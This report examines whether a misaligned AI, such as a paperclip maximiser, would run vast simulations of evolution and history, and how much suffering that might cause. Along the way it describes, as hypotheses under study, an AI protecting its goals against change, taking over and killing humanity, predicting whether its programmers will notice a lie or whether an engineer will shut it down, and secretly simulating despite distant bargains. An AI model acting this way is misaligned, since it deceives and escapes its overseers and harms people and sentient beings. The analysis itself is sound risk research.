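# Would a misaligned AI simulate many histories, and how much suffering would that cause?

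## What is the argument that a misaligned AI would simulate many histories?

Some writers on the long-term future think that a powerful AI pursuing goals its makers never intended would run enormous numbers of detailed computer simulations of evolution and history, and that the simulated creatures might suffer. If they are right, the total could exceed all the suffering in Earth's past. The literature on this is small and mostly speculative, and much of it consists of short passages in essays on broader topics.

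The standard example of a misaligned AI is one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, a goal that has nothing to do with people, animals or pain. Suppose this AI has taken over the solar system and is spreading outwards. It may meet other civilisations, or AIs they built, that could compete with it for the matter it needs to make paperclips. To find out what it may meet, the AI simulates a young planet, lets life evolve there and records what appears. Then it changes the planet's chemistry or climate and starts over. After enough runs, it has a fair estimate of how often intelligence evolves and which goals tend to prevail. If the simulations are detailed enough, though, each run may also contain hundreds of millions of years of animals starving, falling ill and eating one another. Their pain would be a side effect, and the AI would have no reason to prevent it because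 doing so wouldn't produce more paperclips.

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2011) argues that a universe of paperclips would not be painless. An AI with enough general intelligence to defeat humanity, he argues, would also do science, perhaps including experiments on sentient creatures, and would need a large workforce of intelligent robots for its mines and factories. He thinks an AI too simple to do these things would also be too simple to wipe out humanity.

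### The terms

In this report, a *misaligned AI* is an AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and is powerful enough to control large resources. An *instrumental reason* is a reason to do something because it serves another goal. For example, knowing some biology may help the paperclip AI protect its paperclips, even though it does not value that knowledge for its own sake.

A *simulated history* is a computer model of a whole course of events, run from a chosen starting point. An *ancestor simulation* is a simulated history of the simulator's own forerunners, detailed enough that the people in it might be conscious. An *evolutionary simulation* follows the evolution of living things, including all the animals that never become intelligent. Writers do not always distinguish the last two. For example, *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the Center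 on Long-Term Risk (a research group that works on preventing large-scale suffering), uses "ancestor simulations" for models of evolution on planets with varying starting conditions. The difference matters for counting, because an evolutionary simulation might run for a billion simulated years without producing anyone who resembles a person.

*Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. *Mind crime* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for moral harm done inside an AI's computations, for example to conscious beings it models.

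Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define an *s-risk*, or suffering risk, as a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. The definition doesn't depend on how much happiness exists alongside the suffering, so a future could be pleasant for nearly everybody and still contain a catastrophe of this kind. Sotala and Gloor count two different cases as suffering outcomes: one in which a fraction of a vast population suffers terribly, and one in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones.

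The last term is *expected value*, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Tomasik gives an example with invented numbers. Let space colonisation under humane human values be worth −0.5 units, because it would still cause some suffering, and let colonisation under any other values be worth −1. If the odds between them are even, then

0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.75.

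Now suppose that if Earth did not colonise the region, aliens would do so with probability *P*, also with a value of −1. The expected value of staying at home is then −*P*, so colonising is better only if *P* is above 0.75. The units are placeholders, but the method shows that an unlikely outcome can dominate the sum if it is bad enough. Much of the case for worrying about simulated histories depends on this.

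### The premises

The literature mostly presents the argument in fragments. Put in order, it needs six premises:

1. A misaligned AI gains lasting control over very large resources.
2. It has instrumental reasons to simulate histories in detail.
3. It can afford to run a great many of these simulations.
4. Some of the simulated beings are sentient.
5. Their lives contain a great deal of suffering.
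6. The AI has no motive to spare them.

If all six hold, and the numbers are large enough, the result is an s-risk.

The case for lasting control starts from the claim that a few subgoals help with almost any final goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay lists getting smarter, staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping one's goals unchanged. The last of these makes the control last. An AI judges plans by its current goals, and a future in which it has different goals is usually bad by that standard, so it guards its current ones, possibly for millions or billions of years. Tomasik (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, adds that almost any goal would favour expansion into space, if only to build supercomputers and learn more. He allows exceptions, such as an AI that settles for a good-enough result, which might kill everyone and never leave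 Earth.

A misaligned AI could simulate histories to learn about aliens or to predict human behaviour. The philosopher Bradford Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, argues that simulation would be instrumentally valuable under a wide range of final goals, since nearly any agent does better when it can test its options before choosing. He therefore expects superintelligent systems to run large simulations, regardless of any moral harm, unless their designers take care to prevent it. But he is not certain they will. Assuming that large simulations with conscious minds become feasible, he gives about a 15% chance that humans lose control to artificial agents and that those agents choose not to run such simulations on a large scale.

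Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity might eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. Those figures make almost any number of simulations look feasible, but simulating a planet would take far more computing power than simulating a mind. In a 2014 essay, Tomasik doubts that a computer smaller than a planet could reproduce the planet's exact physics. If he is right, an AI with billions of planets as hardware could copy at most billions of worlds exactly. To simulate more, it would have to simplify them, perhaps by modelling rock and weather in outline and only living cells in fine detail.

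Each detail the AI leaves out reduces the computation a simulation needs, but may also make it less likely that anyone inside feels anything. For example, a population model that stores only the number of rabbits doesn't simulate any individual rabbit that could feel something. The argument therefore needs a middle range of detail, coarse enough for the AI to run many simulations but fine enough for them to contain minds. Nobody knows how wide that range is. Saad puts the chance that large-scale simulations with conscious minds become feasible at about 60%, provided that technological progress does not halt in the next century. This is one philosopher's estimate, and he also expects that simulations without conscious minds would outnumber those with them.

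The premise about suffering is based on how animals die in nature. Tomasik says most wild animals die in pain soon after birth. A faithful model of evolution would reproduce that pattern, since early death on a huge scale is a large part of how natural selection works.

The Center on Long-Term Risk essay argues that greater intelligence makes an AI better at pursuing its objective but doesn't change the objective. This is a reply to the common belief that a superintelligent machine would see that causing suffering is wrong and stop. The essay gives the example of an AI whose sole objective is to minimise spam email. The AI may understand every moral objection to killing the people who send spam, but that understanding won't change what it does. The same would be true of objections to painful simulations.

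An AI that is indifferent to simulated animals also has no motive to hurt them. They would suffer only if their suffering came with detail that the AI wanted for some other purpose. If a model in which nothing feels pain gave equally good answers with less computation, the AI would use that model. So the argument needs the premises about detail and sentience as well as the premise about motives.

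All six have to be true, which lowers the odds. For illustration, if each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be 0.8^6, or about 26%. At 50% each, it would be about 1.6%. But even a small probability matters when the amount of suffering could be so large. A 1.6% chance of a thousand times all of Earth's past suffering is an expected sixteen times Earth's past suffering.

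### The stronger claim

Some people go further and conclude that the expected suffering in such simulations is so large that it should dominate how we assess existential risk. An *existential risk*, as Bostrom defines it, threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to drastically and permanently curtail its potential. Most discussion of misaligned AI treats human extinction as the worst case, followed by a future of roughly zero value. On the stronger claim, the value of the future after a takeover might be far below zero, and the simulated suffering would be a greater harm than the deaths of everyone alive.

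Besides the six premises, the stronger claim requires comparing the amount of suffering in simulated histories with the amount from every other future source. It also requires a moral judgement about how suffering weighs against the good lives that extinction would prevent. Someone could accept all six premises and still think that losing a flourishing future among the stars would be worse.

The Center on Long-Term Risk essay comes close to the stronger claim. It argues that most of the future's expected suffering lies in scenarios where a superintelligent AI colonises space, unless we are very confident that digital minds cannot suffer. But that total covers sentient robot workers, wars between civilisations and minds that an AI creates because it values minds, as well as simulated histories, and the essay does not say what share comes from the simulations. It also anticipates the objection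 that its reasoning is "Pascalian", meaning that it lets a tiny chance of a vast outcome outweigh everything else. It replies that smarter-than-human AI and space colonisation are both consistent with the known laws of nature. This is a decent defence of the premises about control and resources, but it does little to support the premise that an AI would choose to simulate histories in painful detail.

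Even people who work on s-risks disagree about how likely they are. Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* acknowledges that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

### Where the idea comes from

Tomasik first wrote his essay in December 2011 and kept revising it until 2019. In the passage on sentient simulations, he describes a superintelligence that studies extraterrestrials by simulating evolution vast numbers of times on different kinds of planets. In the section on paperclip AIs, he extends the worry about suffering to machines with no human values. He considered how finely an AI could simulate other planets in the 2014 essay.

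Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014, brought mind crime to a much wider audience. His case is more about people than animals. As Sotala and Gloor describe it, an AI creates simulated humans detailed enough to be conscious, puts them in various situations to study human psychology and sociology, and then destroys them. Sotala and Gloor also discuss simulations of the evolutionary history of life on Earth, which an AI might run for general scientific purposes or to estimate whether it should expect to meet other civilisations. They note that such simulations could repeat the suffering of wild animals in Earth's past.

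Saad's 2023 report gathered the scattered discussion and set it alongside the possible benefits of simulations, such as testing ways to prevent a nuclear war. Saad, a researcher at Utrecht University and a fellow of the Sentience Institute, is outside the Center on Long-Term Risk, but he cites Tomasik as well as Sotala and Gloor. The Center published Tomasik's 2014 essay, and its beginner's guide credits an earlier piece by Gloor for the example of simulated evolution. These writers cite one another, so the number of times the argument appears in print is little evidence of how well it has stood up to criticism.

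### How it differs from other ways an AI could cause suffering

Sotala and Gloor divide the suffering that a superintelligence might cause into three categories:

- **Suffering subroutines** are programs or robots that do the AI's work and can feel pain, because pain turned out to be an efficient way of steering them.
- **Mind crime** covers sentient beings that the AI simulates, or creates in order to threaten someone.
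- **Flawed realisation** is what happens when an AI gets human values mostly right and one mistake ruins the result, for instance by giving too much weight to some old value that glorifies suffering.

Simulated histories fall under mind crime, though the labels are not standard. Saad discusses an AI's historical simulations, along with virtual workers, under the heading of suffering and subjugated subroutines.

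Whatever they are called, workers and simulated animals differ in practice, because the AI designs its workers and can give them any inner life that gets the work done. If painless workers are as good as suffering ones, it loses nothing by building painless ones. A simulated animal, though, has whatever feelings simulated evolution has given it, and an AI that removed the pain might get wrong answers about how such animals behave and which of them survive. The beginner's guide makes this point about fidelity and adds that an AI might leave the suffering in just to save time and effort.

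The guide calls an s-risk *agential* when somebody intends the harm, as a sadistic dictator might, and *incidental* when the harm is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. It includes detailed simulations of evolution among its examples of incidental harm. Sotala and Gloor draw a similar line within mind crime, between an AI that is indifferent to the minds it simulates and one that creates suffering minds to extort concessions from an opponent who cares about them. A painless substitute would be useless to the extortionist, because its threat depends on the suffering. The paperclip AI replaying evolution would lose nothing by switching to a painless substitute that gave the same answers and took no more computing power.

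## Why would an AI indifferent to us want to simulate histories?

An AI that cared nothing for simulated creatures would simulate histories only for what it could learn from them. The proposed motives differ in how much the AI would learn and which period of history it would have to simulate. The period greatly affects the amount of suffering, because two billion years of microbes contain no animal that could feel pain, while one century of human life contains billions of people.

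### How common are other civilisations?

Suppose the paperclip AI controls the solar system and wants to know how soon it will run into a competitor. One clue is that nobody has seen any sign of another civilisation, even though the Milky Way has over a hundred billion stars, many of them older than the Sun. This puzzle is called *Fermi's paradox*, and the *Great Filter* is whatever usually stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation that others could see.

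A planet has to pass several steps before anyone could notice its inhabitants from afar. Chemistry has to produce a living cell, simple cells have to give rise to complex ones, some of those have to evolve into animals, one animal species has to invent technology, and that species has to last long enough to spread into space. If a galaxy has 10^10 suitable planets and each of these five steps succeeds one time in a hundred, the expected number of visible civilisations is 10^10 × (1/100)^5 = 1. The numbers are invented, but they show that we can learn only the combined odds of all the steps from an empty sky, not which step is the hard one.

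Saad suggests using simulations to test explanations of the paradox, with humanity's prospects in mind. If the simulations put the filter early, that would be good news, because the obstacle that stops most planets would be behind us. An AI that had already got rid of humanity could use the answer to estimate its chances of meeting a rival. If life hardly ever starts, the AI can expect a nearly empty universe. If life is common but technological species nearly always destroy themselves, there are many living planets, and a few of them may produce a rival over a billion years. The AI would want to reach those planets first.

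Earth's history is poor evidence of how often evolution produces a species that can build AI. Any AI built by an evolved species will find that evolution succeeded on its home planet, however rarely that happens elsewhere. To estimate the rate, the AI would need to count failures as well as successes, which it could do by simulating evolution on many planets.

Much of this replaying wouldn't involve minds, though. If the AI is unsure how often life begins, it should simulate chemistry, and if it is unsure how often simple cells become complex ones, it should simulate cells. Nothing suffers in either simulation. The AI would need to simulate animals only if it is unsure how often they lead to a technological species, and people only if it is unsure how often such a species survives.

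The AI could also learn what is out there by exploring, without simulating anything. It would learn a lot if, for example, the first ten million planets it reached were lifeless. But travel is slow, because the Milky Way alone is about 100,000 light years across, and telescopes show remote galaxies only as they were millions or billions of years ago. A rival that set out from 100 million light years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about a million years after the first light from its expansion. So an AI that wants to prepare for rivals has some reason to estimate what is out there before it can see it.

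### What kinds of AI does evolved life build?

An AI might also simulate histories to learn what its rivals want, as well as how many there are. *Our Reality*, an essay from an online forum, is mainly about the claim that our own world is a simulation run by a paperclip maximiser, but the motive it describes doesn't depend on that claim. In the essay, the AI expects to meet other superintelligences as it expands. There are too many possible artificial minds to work through, but evolution can produce only a much narrower range of creatures, so the AI simulates those creatures to see what minds they build.

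The results would help it decide how much of its matter to put into weapons, avoid wars that leave both sides worse off, and begin trading on good terms before the two sides have met. For example, if most AIs would accept a border halfway between themselves and the paperclip AI, it could offer one and put more of its matter into paperclips.

*Our Reality* also suggests which worlds the AI would pick. It would run more simulations of civilisations on old planets, because an AI that arose early has had more time to spread and will hold more space. It would also run more simulations of reckless species than of careful ones. Reckless species may build AIs that want almost anything, so the simulator needs a bigger sample of them than of careful species, whose AIs share their makers' values and so have a small range of goals.

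For this purpose, the AI would need to simulate the last decades or centuries before a species builds a superintelligence, but it may not need the half-billion years of animals before that. One commenter on *Our Reality* gives an example from poker. You could test a poker program by having it play 100 million complete hands. Or you could play out 100,000 opening deals 100 times each, then play the 10,000 with the least predictable results another 1,000 times each. That comes to 20 million hands, most of them from deals whose outcome is in doubt. An AI that sampled histories this way would rerun close elections and near-miss assassinations far more often than the age of the dinosaurs. Each answer would involve fewer starving animals, but a larger share of the simulated creatures would be people.

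According to the essay, the AI would probably stop each run before the simulated species finishes building its own superintelligence. A simulated superintelligence might find a way to affect the outside world, and real superintelligences elsewhere might take the simulation as a hostile act. But stopping early would make the simulation less useful, because the AI would have to guess what the superintelligence would have wanted by studying its makers, and the makers of a misaligned AI are by definition wrong about what it will want.

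Another commenter doubts that creatures like us could invent an AI the simulators hadn't already thought of. That may be true, but I suspect the objection misunderstands what the simulators want.

 The simulator could have a complete list of possible AIs and still not know which of them are common.

The essay itself raises a more damaging doubt, which is that superintelligences might all treat one another in much the same way, whatever they want. If any expanding AI defends what it holds and bargains when it would lose more by fighting, the paperclip AI can predict how a rival will behave from how much matter and energy the rival controls. It would need to know the rival's goals only to work out what to offer in trade, and it could ask about those when they met.

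Caspar Oesterheld, cited by Tomasik, suggests a stronger reason for the AI to find out about rivals early. Even if it has no competitors on Earth, the possibility of competitors from elsewhere may still push it to build more powerful successors before it can check that they share its goals. It has to decide how long to spend checking before it meets any rivals. If rivals are rare, it can take its time, but if they are common and aggressive, it may have to accept some risk that its successors won't care about paperclips.

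Tomasik also expects AIs to simulate wars to plan them. He has in mind a much improved version of *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that game-playing programs use to choose a move by playing out many possible continuations. He thinks something better will probably replace it, but he doubts that planning will ever work without some kind of simulation. These simulations would be of possible futures, though, and the fighters in them might be machines, so they add little to the case that an AI would replay evolution.

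### Bargaining with agents it will never meet

An AI might try to cooperate with agents in galaxies so far away, and receding so fast, that no signal from here will ever reach them. In *acausal cooperation*, agents that never interact each act on what they infer the other would do.

Take a paperclip AI here and a staple AI in a galaxy beyond reach. Each could make some of what the other wants. Nothing the paperclip AI does can affect the staple AI, but if the two reason in similar ways, the paperclip AI's decision to make staples is evidence that the staple AI is making paperclips. Let *c* be the cost of cooperating, *b* the benefit if the other side cooperates too, and *q* the amount by which one's own decision to cooperate raises the probability that the other side does. Then cooperating pays if

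*q* × *b* > *c*.

If the benefit is ten times what the AI gives up, *q* has to be above 10% for the AI to cooperate. An AI that counts only what its choice causes will set *q* at zero and never cooperate. Even an AI that treats its choice as evidence about what others will choose may find *q* very small. Tomasik raises the possibility that our decisions correlate with those of aliens, but assumes that the correlations between civilisations on different planets are weak.

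To cooperate in this way, the AI has to know what its partners want and how they reason. It can't ask them, so it might simulate the kinds of history that produce them. A distant AI's goals depend on how its makers trained it, which depends on their culture, which depends on how they evolved. The AI could therefore need to simulate very long histories that include social animals and people.

The writer Scott Alexander takes the idea further, imagining advanced civilisations in separate universes that simulate one another until their values and actions align. *Universes Out of Sync* (Heinen, 2022) argues that acausal trade is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. If so, it gives an AI no reason to simulate histories. The inequality above suggests that this conclusion is too strong for imperfect simulations, because a poor model of the partner lowers *q* but cooperation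 can still be worthwhile if the benefit is large enough. This objection only applies to an AI that accepts its own choices as evidence about distant strangers, and decision theorists disagree about whether it should.

The AI's goal matters as well. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, suggests deliberately giving an AI a reason to trade, as a fallback in case its makers fail to give it good values. The AI would want other AIs to build a "cookie", a small object such as a particular data file that costs them almost nothing. Leaving out a tiny extra term, its utility would be

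*U* = *U*₁(1 + *γU*₂),

where *U*₁ might be the number of paperclips it makes, *U*₂ is the fraction of other AIs that build a cookie, and *γ* is the weight it gives to cookies. Suppose *γ* is 0.1 and the AI controls 10^11 galaxies. Persuading 1% of the other AIs to build a cookie multiplies its utility by 1.001, so it would give up about 0.1% of its galaxies for that, or 10^8. (Bostrom's own figure is 10^9, but his formula gives 10^8.) An AI with that much to gain would care what its partners want.

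An ordinary paperclip maximiser might have nothing to gain from trade. Bostrom points out that it may value only the paperclips it makes itself, and not those in other galaxies. The incentive can also disappear if superintelligences are rare. Suppose the AI cares about the fraction of all regions of space that contain a cookie, and only one region in 10^200 contains a superintelligence. Full cooperation would then raise *U*₂ by at most 10^−200, and the AI wouldn't give up a single paperclip for that. And if cookies will exist anyway because other AIs are providing them, the AI can free ride, which Bostrom thinks could reduce trade to very little.

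His scheme also suggests an easier alternative to simulation. The other AIs don't know exactly which data file counts as a cookie, but they can narrow the options down to a manageable set and make all of them. He thinks a superintelligence could easily make a septillion (10^24) different kinds. If guessing is that easy, an AI doesn't have to simulate a partner's evolution to find out what the partner would like.

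### Is the AI itself in a simulation?

The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an entry on mind crime for the online reference work Arbital, gives three possible reasons why an AI with almost any goal might model other civilisations in great detail:

- It thinks there may be aliens near Earth that nobody has noticed, perhaps because it has been considering Fermi's paradox.
- It treats itself as a physical part of the world and asks what could be producing its experiences. A computer run by aliens is one candidate.
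- It chooses as if it were deciding for every copy of itself, including copies inside alien simulations, and its goal gives weight to what follows from those copies' choices.

The last two are about the possibility that the AI is in a simulation. Yudkowsky notes that the AI only has to take seriously some explanation of its inputs other than the obvious one, and it can do that without suspecting that the whole Earth is fake. For instance, a paperclip AI about to seize power might wonder whether it is in a test aliens set up to see what it does.

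To judge how likely that is, the AI might simulate civilisations to estimate how many run such tests and what they do with the results. But this would change its behaviour only if it could also work out what the testers want. Some might reward an AI for sparing its makers, and others for killing them. If the AI has no idea which is more common, the possible rewards cancel out and it may as well carry on making paperclips. To do better, it would have to model the values of the testers, who may be far more intelligent than the species they came from.

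Modelling distant civilisations could be dangerous. Yudkowsky argues that humans shouldn't let an AI think about distant civilisations in much detail until they are extremely confident that it is safe, because the AI's model of a civilisation might contain a hostile superintelligence. A model that can predict a hostile mind accurately may be capable enough to do harm, so a misaligned AI has the same reason to be cautious for its own sake.

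### Predicting people

An AI that hasn't yet taken over has to deal with people, so it has reason to predict whether its programmers will notice a lie and how a government will respond to a threat. This is the least speculative motive, because any AI that works among people benefits from predicting them. Yudkowsky points out that even reading the instructions on a toaster oven involves working out what their writer meant.

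An AI's best model of a person might itself be a person. Some existing prediction methods run many versions of a system and compare them with what happens. An AI that did this with people could run many models of each person, so a world of seven billion people could lead to many times seven billion models. Yudkowsky thinks the resulting harm could be orders of magnitude larger than the Holocaust.

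He also gives a reason to doubt that an advanced AI would work this way. A good model might represent a range of possible people as a set of probabilities, without computing any one of them in full. He doesn't find this entirely reassuring, since even such a model could contain enough of a person to matter morally.

The need to predict humans is a limited motive for simulating histories, mainly because it requires only short simulations and doesn't last. To predict whether an engineer will shut it down this afternoon, the AI has to simulate an afternoon, or perhaps a few years of the engineer's life, but not the evolution of mammals. Once the humans are dead or powerless, there is little left to predict. The motive is therefore strong while the AI has modest computing power, but mostly gone by the time it has the resources of a galaxy. After that, it could still want to study humans as one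 example of a species that builds AIs, but this is the sampling motive again.

### General science

Tomasik imagines scientists simulating organisms that might have evolved but didn't, to explore the range of possible minds. He suggests they might run decillions (a decillion is 10^33) of *reinforcement learners* (programs that learn from rewards and penalties) that are self-aware enough to feel pain as well as pleasure.

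Saad lists many other things researchers could study with simulations, but he has human researchers in mind, and an indifferent AI would have no use for some of his examples. He suggests replaying human evolution to see whether our moral beliefs would have come out differently. A different outcome might show that we have no good grounds for those beliefs, but a paperclip AI wouldn't care whether we do. It might care about another of his topics, how a society's values change over time, because it will want its distant colonies to go on valuing paperclips for millions of years. Saad also mentions improving intelligent systems by artificial selection over many generations. An AI could breed better problem-solvers this way, though they would be more like workers than like the inhabitants of a simulated history.

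Curiosity is a weak motive for an AI that values knowledge only as a means. If the AI wants to make paperclips, at some point simulating more species won't help it build a better factory. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake would have a stronger motive. Suppose a company trains an AI to do research, and the AI ends up wanting to make as many discoveries as it can. That AI is misaligned too, and it would have no obvious reason to stop simulating histories, since every new evolutionary history contains facts that no earlier one did.

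### Is the information worth its cost?

An AI should spend resources on information only if the information might change what it does. To illustrate how much it might spend, suppose light defences take up 1% of the paperclip AI's resources and heavy defences take up 5%. If strong rivals turn up and it has only light defences, it loses a further 50%. It puts the chance of strong rivals at 10%.

With light defences, the AI's expected loss is 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 6% of its resources. Heavy defences would use only 5%, so it builds those. If it could find out for certain whether strong rivals were coming, it would build heavy defences only when it needed them, and its expected loss would fall to 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%. Knowing is therefore worth 3.6% of everything it has. If the chance of strong rivals is only 0.1%, the same calculation gives about 0.046%, which for an AI with 10^11 galaxies is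 about 46 million galaxies.

Simulations could be worth the computing power, despite the common objection that they would waste it. So much is at stake that even a slight improvement in the AI's plans could justify an enormous amount of research. But that research has no value to the AI if the results wouldn't change what it does. If heavy defences take no more resources than light ones, perhaps because the same factories can make both weapons and paperclips, the AI will build heavy defences whatever the simulations would show.

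These figures are also only an upper limit on the resources the AI would spend to get the information. It will use whichever source requires the fewest resources, and that might be theory rather than simulation. Saad gives the best reason to think theory won't be enough. He argues that even a superintelligence will have too little computing power to predict a society or a climate exactly from basic physics. It will need approximations, and simulations are often good at providing them.

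However, one of his examples supports the opposite conclusion. He cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for modelling proteins, as an advance in simulation technology. But it predicts a protein's final shape from patterns it has learned, without following the atoms as the protein folds. An AI might similarly run some detailed histories of civilisations, learn the patterns, and then predict the rest without running them.

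It also needs each answer only once. After it has estimated how often intelligence evolves, it can send the estimate to all its colonies, which takes far fewer resources than repeating the research. The total number of simulations then depends on how many it needs for a good estimate, and doesn't grow just because the AI acquires more stars. If the universe were divided among many AIs that didn't trust one another, there would be more simulations, because each AI would do its own research.

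Simulating evolution also takes energy that the AI could have used to make paperclips. The AI can turn the computer into paperclips when it has finished, but it can't recover the energy. Delay also reduces how much matter the AI can reach, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies away. Information about rivals would be most useful early in the AI's expansion, but that is also when computing takes the most away from making paperclips.

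How much these drawbacks matter depends on the AI's goal. But an AI need not be cautious to run simulations instead of putting everything into expansion. The AI in the example above was neutral about risk, since it simply minimised its expected losses, and it was still willing to use resources to get information.

Caution does make a large difference for an AI whose goal is easy to satisfy. For example, an AI might want one particular paperclip to exist for as long as possible. It already has the paperclip, so it can only use more resources to make the paperclip safer. If simulating a trillion civilisations would reduce the risk of an alien attack from one in a billion to one in two billion, it has no better use for the energy. The objection that simulations use up resources almost disappears for this AI. An AI that only needed the paperclip to be probably safe would do much less.

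An impatient AI would have less reason to simulate histories. If it discounts the future by 1% a year, it values a paperclip 10,000 years from now at about 2 × 10^−44 of a paperclip today. It wouldn't care about a war with aliens in ten million years, though it might still simulate its programmers.

The motive to simulate whole histories is therefore strongest in a patient AI that expects rivals, can't predict them from theory, and has either vast holdings to protect or no other use for its resources. Some misaligned AIs might fit this description, but an AI could be indifferent to us without fitting it.

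### Could cooperation make AIs hold back?

Acausal cooperation might also give an AI a reason not to run these simulations. Suppose the AI follows the compromise that it and its distant partners would reach if they could meet and bargain. Compromises tend to favour aims that many parties share, and a dislike of suffering could be one such aim. Reward-trained systems avoid their own penalties, and concern for the pain of others seems more common in animals that help to raise one another's young, such as elephants, dogs and meerkats. If intelligence usually evolves in species like these, and they train their AIs on records of their own behaviour, then many AIs across the universe might have picked up some of that concern.

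"Don't create new suffering" is also a simple rule, and simple aims are easier for a distant partner to predict. The AI could infer from Earth's history, without simulating any potential partners, that many of them accept the rule and would rather it didn't simulate painful histories, including theirs. Only a simulation could reveal the finer details of their values, but the partners would object to such simulations. Each AI would therefore leave those details out of the bargain and settle for a rougher understanding of the others instead of running the simulations.

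The argument is attractive because an indifferent AI gives up little. It has no wish to cause pain, so the partners only have to make up for the information it loses. In the earlier inequality, *c* is the value of that information, which may be small.

But the argument assumes that acausal cooperation works and that the AI engages in it. If Heinen is right, or if the AI considers only what its choices cause, it has no bargain to keep. The original worry was about AIs like a paperclip maximiser that cares only about its own paperclips, and such an AI has nothing to gain from distant partners.

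The claim that a dislike of suffering is widespread is also shaky. An AI that avoids its own penalties need not care whether others suffer, just as a person can hate their own toothache and be indifferent to someone else's. The evidence linking shared childcare to empathy comes only from animals on Earth, and the octopus, which is clever and solitary, shows that intelligence can evolve without shared childcare. A misaligned AI is also, by definition, one that did not take on the goals its makers intended. If most civilisations lose control of their AIs, as *Our Reality* supposes humans are on course to do, the agents that end up with the resources may have little of their makers' empathy.

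A minority of compassionate AIs could still be enough, if they cared a lot and the others hardly cared either way. But whether there are enough of them depends on the values of distant AIs, and an AI that was unsure of those values might want to run simulations to find out. No one could check whether it had, so an AI might reason that its partners would behave the same way regardless, and secretly simulate as much as it liked. Under the theory, such reasoning is evidence that its partners are reasoning the same way, but that would only persuade an AI whose *q* is well above zero.

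The bargain is weakest when the AI has the most reason to simulate. An AI that expects a war with a real neighbour may lose everything if it prepares badly, and agents beyond its horizon can't send help. To stop it from simulating, those agents would have to offer something it values more than its survival. They might do better to ask only for painless models, if such models predicted the neighbour equally well.

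## Would anyone inside the simulations suffer?

The argument works only if computations can feel, the AI's simulations are detailed enough to produce feeling, and the lives in them go badly. A simulated deer, for example, might feel nothing because it is only software or because the AI modelled it as a dot on a map. It might also feel a great deal but have a mostly pleasant life.

### Can a computation feel anything?

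*Functionalism* is the view that mental states are defined by what they do, so pain is whatever state is caused by damage to the body and makes the animal pull away, cry out and avoid the same thing in future. *Computational functionalism* adds that this function is a kind of information processing, so a machine could perform it too. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes computational functionalism as a promising but highly debated framework. If computational functionalism is right, a starving deer in a sufficiently faithful simulation would really feel hunger.

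One argument that an electronic brain could feel pain starts with a deer whose neurons are replaced, one by one, with chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did. The deer behaves as before, even once its whole brain is electronic. If it can no longer feel pain, either the pain vanished when one particular neuron was replaced, or it faded away while the deer went on limping and crying out as it always had. Both seem unlikely, so the electronic deer probably still feels pain. But this assumes that a chip can do everything relevant that a neuron does, which opponents deny.

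Functionalism also has strange consequences. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of a nation passing signals in the pattern of a brain's neurons. Computational functionalism implies that the nation as a whole could then be in pain, even if every citizen felt fine. Many people think this is absurd, though it is hard to know how far to trust our intuitions about such an odd case.

On biological accounts, only living things are conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes this position in a prize-winning essay, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*. A familiar argument for this view is that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Functionalists reply that a simulated calculator really does add. The two sides disagree about whether feeling is more like rain or addition, and neither comparison settles the question.

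*Integrated information theory*, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, leads to a similar conclusion for different reasons. It identifies consciousness with the information that a physical system has as a whole, beyond what its parts have separately. The measure of this information is Φ (phi). To see the idea behind early versions of Φ, suppose two switches each copy the other's last position at every tick. You can work out the pair's previous state exactly from its present state, which gives you two bits of information. You can't learn anything about a switch's own past from that switch alone, so the pair has two bits that the parts lack. If each switch copied its own last position instead, each would carry one bit about its own past, and the whole would add nothing.

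On this theory, consciousness depends on how the hardware is wired. An ordinary processor that simulates the crossed switches is not wired like them, so defenders of the theory conclude that even a perfect simulation of a brain would feel next to nothing if it ran on conventional chips. But an AI that planned to simulate nervous systems for millions of years might well find it efficient to lay out its hardware like a nervous system, and Φ could then be high.

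So someone can reject computational functionalism and still expect some digital systems to feel, a distinction that *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) draws. There are many other positions. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a survey of theories, describes them as disparate and unreconciled, with their proponents partly talking past one another.

### What do experts think?

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, whether a computer system could in principle have subjective experience. The median answer was a 90% chance. For brain simulations it was 88%, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems such as chatbots. The figure for brain simulations is the closest available to an expert estimate for simulated animals. But Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups that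 study digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably includes too many people who take the idea seriously.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of a broader group, 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher put the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. On average, they gave a 29% chance that no AI system ever would, although the median was 10%. If digital experience is impossible, no AI system will ever have it, so the average chance these researchers give to its being impossible should be at most roughly 29%.

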